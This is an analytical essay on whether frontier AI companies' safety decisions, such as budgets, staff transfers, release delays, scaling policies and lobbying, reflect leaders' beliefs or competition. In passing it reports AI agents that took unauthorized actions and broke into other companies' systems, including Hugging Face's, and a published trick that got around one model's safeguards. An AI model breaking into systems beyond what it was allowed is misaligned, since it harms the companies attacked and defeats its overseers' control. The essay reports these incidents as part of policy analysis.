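None of the leading American developers routinely publishes a safety budget. Anthropic had to disclose much more than usual in 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public, and American regulators require companies to file a detailed document called an S-1 first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects.

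No safety budget has emerged so far from Anthropic's S-1 filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives ten main takeaways from a close reading, including figures for cash and computing commitments but none for safety spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists new text about AI safety among the additions in an amended version, along with third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and computing commitments of $895.4 billion. The filing is long and could still contain a safety figure, but Anthropic does not have to give one, because American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development spending without separating out safety.

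Anthropic tells different audiences different things about how much it will give up for safety. Mowshowitz thought its S-1 played down both the danger of AI and how much the company would give up. Amodei has written for a general audience that Anthropic gave up revenue or a large part of its lead "at many points" and has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Companies have an incentive to tell investors that they will make money and critics that they will sometimes choose not to. A published safety budget would be better evidence than either description.

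The other companies disclose even less, and much of what outsiders know about their staff comes from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of human-level AI and that about 16 remained. Google DeepMind's team for this work reported the same month that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023, but that percentage doesn't show how many people it had. At xAI, as the previous section described, reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

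### Anthropic's staff transfers

Anthropic has been more open about moving people into safety and security work, which it announced twice in autumn 2026.

| Announced | Who moved | New work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | About 150 product engineers, starting in April | Security, reliability and privacy |
| November 2026 | Dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
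| November 2026, still under way | More than 100 others from the teams that build its models, including several senior leaders | Safety and security |

The product engineers' transfer was temporary. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old job, and product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. The dozens of technical staff moved indefinitely, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported. The numbers can't simply be added up, because Anthropic also gave safeguard and security work to some pretraining researchers in the summer, and the November figures may include them. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model.)

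These transfers cost little in salaries. If 300 people cost $1 million a year each, the total would be $300 million, or less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic gives up more by losing what those people would otherwise have built. Moving senior pretraining staff could delay the next model, which would hurt the company in a close race. In a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter named RogerDearnaley cited the transfers as evidence that Anthropic was doing more than announcing a delay.

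Anthropic also had reasons to move staff that don't depend on its leaders' fear of catastrophe. Product engineers began moving in April, two months after Anthropic first had its most powerful models and months before the incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies. A company with a model worth billions of dollars would want to stop thieves from copying it, whatever its chief executive believed. By November, former allies were also criticising Anthropic publicly, and it had been forced to explain its agents' break-ins. Moving model-building staff to alignment work is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than moving product engineers to security, because security directly protects the company's property.

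Anthropic could afford all of this. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it is unknown whether Amodei would protect safety work in a financial crisis. Computing power was harder to get. Rijo reported that spending $5 billion on short-term computing power turned Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The share of its chips that Anthropic gave to safety researchers during that shortage is not public, but it would be much more informative than the number of people it moved.

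### Why the figures are hard to compare

Even if companies published their safety budgets, outsiders could not compare them, because there is no agreed definition of safety work. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 30 study alignment, 50 build safeguards against misuse, 120 protect the company's systems from hackers, and 100 make its products more reliable. The company could truthfully say that 3 percent of its technical staff work on safety if it counted only alignment, or 8, 20 or 30 percent as it added the other groups in that order. The engineers Anthropic transferred to "security, reliability and privacy" would all count as safety staff under the broadest definition, and none would under the narrowest.

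Much safety work is also product development. Fortune used the heading "Safety leads to sales" in its profile of Anthropic. Amodei helped write a 2017 paper on training AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. He and his co-authors were interested in safety, but the technique later made ChatGPT much more useful. The same research could correctly have been classified as a safety expense in 2017 and as product development in 2022.

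Some safety costs never appear in a research budget. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. In a 2025 paper, its researchers reported that one set of classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run a model. This large cost rises with the number of users, but a company could easily record it as part of the cost of serving customers. If engineers could do the same checks with a tenth of the computing power, safety spending would fall without making anyone less safe.

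It also matters whether a safety spending figure is a share or a total. A company that spends 10 percent of a $2 billion research budget on safety spends $200 million, while one that spends 2 percent of a $30 billion budget spends $600 million. The second company's safety researchers have three times as much money, but they may also have more to do, since a company with more models and more users has more that can go wrong. The share is more useful for testing whether leaders' beliefs matter because it better reflects what they care about, provided that both companies define safety in the same way.

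Someone with access inside the companies could apply the same definition of safety spending to all of them. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" as embedded evaluators, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Evaluators with this access could record who works on what and how many chips each team uses.

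### Three companies that held back in 2022

Release dates are public, so they are easier to compare than budgets. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The company wrote in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it had decided to use the model for safety research first, and that it began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude's release, and became the best-known AI company in the world.

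Leaders' beliefs are a natural explanation for this delay. Anthropic's founders said they did not want to speed up the field, and the company faced no obvious pressure from regulators to wait. Limited computing power may also have played a part, since a start-up would have struggled to serve millions of people. Anthropic also could not have known how much it was giving up, because even OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular.

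However, Google was also holding back a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had refused requests from LaMDA's creators to release it, saying that it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. In December 2022 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Google earned most of its money from search, which relied on people trusting its results, so it had a commercial reason not to release a chatbot that made things up.

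OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it spent six months making it safer. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude, although Microsoft's Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 since February. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. The three companies had different leaders and gave different reasons for holding a model back for months. But after ChatGPT had shown how large the market was, they all released one within eight days of each other. This pattern fits the competition explanation better than any one of the delays does.

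Anthropic's restraint does not seem to have slowed its rivals. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had rushed ChatGPT out partly because they worried that other companies would release chatbots first. If so, one company's unreleased chatbot may have helped speed up another's launch, as in models of AI races where a developer cuts its precautions because it thinks a rival is close behind.

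### Hurried launches in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's next major launch, GPT-4o, went differently. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its employees.

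Altman ran OpenAI both when it spent six months testing GPT-4 and when it spent a week testing GPT-4o, so his leadership alone can't explain the difference. Competition had become much fiercer in between, but it shouldn't be blamed for the whole difference, because GPT-4o was not much more capable than the model it replaced and probably needed less testing. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days to examine even OpenAI's newest and most capable models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

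Companies also released models before publishing the safety reports that were supposed to accompany them. OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Google described the first version as experimental, but sixty British members of parliament accused the company in August 2025 of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, had signed the same statement on extinction as Altman.

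Anthropic also rushed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a 2025 Bloomberg profile. The model came out on 24 February 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had unsettled the industry five weeks earlier, xAI had released Grok 3 a week earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later. The four launches were so close together that the companies probably considered one another's releases when choosing their dates.

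Anthropic published its safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the day of the launch, which OpenAI and Google failed to do in the cases above. A company whose leaders value openness would do this, but so would one that sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and security staff may want to read such a report before signing a contract. In early 2025, competition seems to have affected companies' launch timing in similar ways, but they still differed in what they told the public about their models.

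### Restricted access to models that can hack

Anthropic waited much longer to release Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Amodei said the company first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in the meantime Anthropic gave access only to a few partners trying to defend against such attacks. Amodei thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

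The sacrifice could have been large. Amodei has also written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so a four-month delay could use up a whole lead. The choice of partners also fits the stated reason, since a few months' head start lets defenders repair software before attackers can use a similar model. A company that only wanted to seem exclusive could have offered early access to its biggest customers instead.

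Anthropic had other reasons to restrict the model. If criminals used a powerful hacking tool that a company had released, the company would face lawsuits, angry customers and probably new laws. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to offer the model widely, since it had to buy a lot of short-term computing power that summer. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered. The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to delay a very valuable product, but weaker evidence that Amodei's beliefs about human extinction explain the delay.

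Government pressure became clear only after the general release. On 12 June the White House used its national security powers to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another of Anthropic's new models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, so the company had to switch both models off for every customer worldwide, according to The Next Web. Officials were worried about a published trick that allegedly got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the trick had produced only minor, already known weaknesses. The shutdown didn't require anyone at the company to change their mind about the danger, and it is an extreme example of the state deciding when a company can sell a model.

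OpenAI also restricts access to models that are good at hacking. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it wasn't simply copying Anthropic. Axios noted that by September both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first. The companies may have influenced each other, but they also faced the same new problem at about the same time.

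In August 2026, OpenAI was for a while more cautious than Anthropic. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out a critical risk of cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if a model's capabilities outpaced safety work. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. If the more worried leader always ran the more careful company, Anthropic would have slowed down first.

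OpenAI had its own reasons, though. Its agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and a second incident would have been far more damaging. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. Both companies were also preparing to go public.

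Anthropic's release at the start of September was aimed more at customers. The company said its new models would interrupt users less often when its safeguards mistook an ordinary request for a dangerous one. Interventions would fall by 85 percent on medical and biological questions and, for some users, by about 60 percent on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work.

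A classifier can intervene less often without providing less protection. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are malicious, and a classifier stops 10,000 conversations, including 90 of the malicious ones. A better classifier might stop 4,000, or 60 percent fewer, and still catch the same 90. If the company instead made the old classifier less sensitive, interventions could also fall by 60 percent, but it might catch only 50 malicious conversations. Only the share of attacks that get through can distinguish these cases, and neither percentage Anthropic announced measures it.

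Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for months gave the world limited time. By October, as Constantin noted, Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. A restriction by one company can give defenders a head start, but it can keep a capability from attackers only until a less careful developer catches up.

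### A pause while the classifiers improved

In an essay on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He said they did not yet meet the standard that more capable models required. He also announced a delay in training the next model. Johnson reported that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

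The limit on internal use may be the best evidence of conviction here. AI now does much of the programming at these companies, so keeping a new model from staff slows the company's own research, and customers would never have noticed if Anthropic hadn't imposed the limit. But Anthropic also had a selfish reason to be careful after that summer's break-ins, since a badly behaved model with access to the company's systems could do most of its damage inside them.

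Outsiders can't easily check how much the company lost by pausing releases, because a company can describe a gap between models as a safety measure when it needed the time anyway. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes raised this possibility about the training delay, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished one stage of training and be using its chips for the next. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if the company were using such a public statement as cover, somebody inside would probably expose it. That is a reasonable argument against a large deception, but it is less convincing if staff sincerely thought the delay was prudent and it also happened to suit the schedule.

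Anthropic was also under pressure from outside. According to Nolan, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that it was not a safe AI laboratory. The midterm elections that month had shown how unpopular AI had become with voters, and the party that won had promised to regulate it. There were also rumours that Anthropic's models had found ways to break encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the American government first. Neither company has linked that discovery to the pause on releases, but both a worried executive and a worried government would want to keep a model that can do this off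 the market.

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The essay contained much other news, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delays. Still, if shareholders reward a company for holding models back, a chief executive who cared only about the share price might have made the same decision.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed Anthropic. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay with OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI is very unlikely to have made that decision within those few hours, though the essay may well have influenced when it announced the decision. Both companies had been responding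 to the same incidents, critics and election.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The releases since 2022 support his judgment. The pause could become more informative if a competitor launches a clearly better model while Anthropic's classifiers are still below its own standard, because Anthropic would then lose customers by waiting.

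## Written safety policies and how they changed

Anthropic itself set the standard that its classifiers had to meet in November 2026. AI companies write such standards into safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The idea came largely from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and from Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy.

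The policy was based on what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, the company would need stricter safeguards, and it would stop training or releasing such models until those safeguards were ready. For example, a model that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons would need filters on its answers and better protection against theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL) and activated ASL-3, the set for this danger, in May 2025.

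### How the frameworks spread

Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Five of the twelve companies matter most here.

| Company | First version | How it grades danger | Nearest AI summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels | Six weeks before the British summit |
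| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Low, medium, high or critical | Six weeks after the British summit |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" | Four days before the Seoul summit |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Moderate, high or critical | A week before the Paris summit |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Mostly benchmark scores | About the time of the Paris summit |

The later frameworks kept Anthropic's basic structure: a list of dangerous abilities, tests for them, and safeguards that the company must have before it goes further. OpenAI, for instance, would not release a model that it still rated "high" after adding safeguards, and would stop developing one that it still rated "critical". The later frameworks also used Anthropic's measure for deciding when to repeat tests. Anthropic had promised to repeat its tests whenever a model's "effective compute" (training computing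 power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, while OpenAI chose twofold and Google DeepMind sixfold. The three companies are unlikely to have chosen such an unusual unit independently, but each picked its own number, so the followers had presumably thought about what they were copying.

xAI's framework suggests less thought. The company finished it in August 2025, three months after its own deadline, and one of its requirements was that a model should lie less than half the time on a public test of honesty. Like the hospitals that adopted quality management late, xAI had the expected document but seems to have got less out of it.

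At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five in the table, promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set. For a while, most leading Western developers shared Anthropic's commitment to pause, at least in principle.

### Why rivals followed

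Amodei's explanation is the race to the top, in which rivals copy a responsible practice because recruits, and sometimes customers and journalists, reward it. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it works through many separate decisions and people therefore underestimate it. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In February 2026 Anthropic counted the spread of frameworks as a success for this strategy, and wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed "within a few months" (three for OpenAI and eight for Google DeepMind).

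The order in which companies followed Anthropic gives Amodei some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind competed most directly with Anthropic for researchers who worried about AI, and they published well before Meta and xAI. But there is little evidence that rewards from recruits or customers led them to publish. Amodei describes what candidates told other companies about an unnamed "practice X", but he does not say how many mentioned the Responsible Scaling Policy. No company has published how many recruits or customers it lost because it had no framework.

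The rival explanation is that companies wrote the policies because governments asked for them. The British government's request before its 2023 summit covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". A few days before that summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing such a policy. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs around the deadline companies had agreed to there. These dates closely follow the diplomatic calendar, and it is hard to think of anything in the market for researchers that would explain them equally well.

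However, a government request did not always lead a company to publish a framework. Mistral and Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published one by summer 2026, according to the AI Safety Index.

The two explanations also overlap, because the British government's category closely resembled the title of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's example probably reached Meta and xAI through governments more than through job candidates. That would still be a success for Anthropic, but a different one from the success Amodei describes. If market rewards spread a practice, companies should keep it up for as long as the rewards last. If officials spread it, companies need to do only as much as officials check, and the officials in Seoul had no power to punish anyone. (California, New York and the European Union have since made frameworks compulsory for large developers.)

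### Competitor clauses

A company that promises to stop development may be overtaken by a less careful rival. METR therefore suggested an escape clause in its original proposal, and Anthropic included a narrow one in its policy from the start. These competitor clauses, which make a commitment depend on what rivals do, later became broader.

| Date | Company | When it may do less than its framework describes |
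|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | When a rival passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | When other companies do not adopt similar measures |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

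OpenAI's clause is the best known, although Anthropic had put a similar one in a footnote six months earlier. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements, but that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

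The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If OpenAI releases an equally dangerous model, the total might rise only to 1.1 percent, because most attackers could already have used the rival's. If four more companies release such models for the same reason, the total reaches 1.5 percent. None of the six can then reduce it much by restoring its own safeguards, so each has a good argument for not restoring them.

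Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Meta's framework can also make its safeguards depend on what rivals do, because it treats a danger as critical only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That would be hard to show once a rival had released something just as dangerous.

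### The lost commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause and split the company's safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second contains its recommendations for all developers, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

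In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the 2013 racing model, too, a front-runner's lead limits how much it can do for safety. In the second situation, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. In the appendix, Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that would burden Anthropic no more than it burdens the rival, though it doesn't necessarily promise to delay for it.

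Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were careless, and now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. This matters most when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, as it usually will be. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they all have good safeguards. Under the old clause it would probably have had to keep its own strict safeguards, because it could not show that a rival lacked them. Under the new appendix it can carry on with weaker ones, because 60 percent is not "strong evidence".

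### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was that one company's restraint could make the world less safe. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of competition it expected.

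Three other reasons had less to do with rivals. First, tests for dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high either. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research institute, had written that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' hackers is "currently not possible".

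Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some said its employees had told them many times that the policy would bind the company even when it wanted to back out, and that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. They also argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of these policies and that he had always expected them to change a great deal, but he wished the original had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. The escape clause supports part of his defence, because it made the promise conditional from the start, but it doesn't address the complaint, which Williams and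 Freund also make, that Anthropic let people believe otherwise.

Williams and Freund's assessment began as "rather negative" and became more favourable as they studied the details. They thought the main loss was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would cause a public outcry, while keeping it would give everyone else a believable warning. Anthropic also stopped promising security against theft by governments and now only recommends it to the industry. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

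In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgement of the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also began publishing a list of non-binding safety goals. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, although Anthropic still mostly "grades its own homework". They concluded that being honest was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the February 2026 change removed little actual protection, but Anthropic had also spent more than two years getting credit for a promise it was unlikely to keep.

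In April, Anthropic softened the change slightly by adding that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover. By July, it had changed the wording to "would strongly consider" pausing.

### The new policy in autumn 2026

The first serious test of the new policy concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In February, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The company revised it in April and again in July. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

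The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup there was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold at that time.

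The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's criticism is about which side of the threshold Anthropic chose for its public statement. It was METR's second complaint of the year. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", but METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

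Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that she thought the company had already crossed it. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

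Under the old policy, a very similar threshold would have required Anthropic to have security against theft by states, and to pause if it lacked that security and could not use its escape clause. Under the new one, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, assess its models' alignment and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. It has to stop only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors are demonstrably safe, and probably neither was true in November. The training delay that Amodei announced three weeks later therefore appears to have been voluntary.

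Anthropic's defenders can say that the new policy worked as the company had hoped. Anthropic admitted to crossing a line before it had observed the crossing. It would have had good reason to avoid that admission if making it could have halted its research. It also gave METR internal data and interviews from August to October, more access than METR had expected. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed another part of the August report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but had removed nothing.

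Other facts reflect less well on Anthropic. It made its declaration only after METR had published, and in a filing to investors, whom it could not legally mislead. It also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's stated reason, which is that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a safety reason and a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which counted for more. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

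### Which account fits

Leaders' beliefs best explain who published the first written safety policy. Anthropic had no example to copy and published before any law required it, and the people who designed its policy were unusually worried about catastrophe. However, the promise to pause committed Anthropic to little at the time, because the abilities that would trigger a pause seemed years away. Government requests and imitation better explain why other companies followed, since Meta published a framework even though its leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

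Competition explains the loosening of these policies better than leaders' beliefs do. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made their commitments depend on what rivals did, and their three leaders had all signed that statement. There is no sign that Amodei had become less afraid by the time Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Only a month earlier, he had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes a long list of dangers.

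But competition affected Anthropic only indirectly, because no careless rival had yet overtaken it. Its leaders acted on a forecast that one would, and on their belief that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Someone equally afraid of catastrophe who thought racing was the greater danger could have kept the promise to pause and accepted losing the lead. Beliefs also seem to have affected what replaced the promise. Anthropic put new effort into Risk Reports and outside reviews, which slow a company down much less than a pause does.

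## Lobbying and positions on AI safety laws

Supporting a safety law is a stronger commitment than publishing a safety policy, provided that the law requires more than the company already does. A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did, but not a law. Since 2024, four state bills have given AI companies a chance to make that commitment.

| Bill | What it required of the largest developers | Outcome |
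|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety protocols, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | At first, no release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; after amendment, duties close to SB 53's | Signed, December 2025 |
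| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent auditor | Signed, July 2026 |

### California's first attempt

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. It would have required developers to explain how they would turn off a model that went wrong, which Telecomlive's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* called "effectively a kill switch". The original bill would also have let California's attorney general sue a developer before any harm had occurred.

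Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It wanted California to hold developers liable after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. Lawmakers adopted many of its suggestions. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the result "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this".

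OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of the same date, arguing that it would "slow the pace of innovation". According to ThePrint, OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and thought the bill created legal uncertainty. Google and Meta had also written to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, with their concerns. Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. Meta had a particular reason to object because it gave away its models' weights and might have been held responsible for what other people did with them.

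Leaders' fear of extinction predicts these positions poorly. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and asked Congress that month to license powerful models, yet OpenAI took the same side as Meta, whose leaders had not signed. Hassabis also signed, but Google's lobbyists do not work for him. Elon Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, although reviewers later rated his company, xAI, among the least careful.

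Anthropic was the most favourable of the four companies, but its support was lukewarm and came only after it had helped weaken the bill. Liability is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm could be enormous. A company worth $60 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 6 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it much less than the danger warranted. Anthropic's defence is that nobody knew in 2024 which rules would help. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that laws drafted in 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks.

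### Later state laws

After Newsom's veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature passed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but added that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed that it left room for federal rules, and Meta called it "a positive step". TechCrunch reported that both companies had lobbied against the bill. Google took no prominent position, but trade groups it belonged to opposed the bill.

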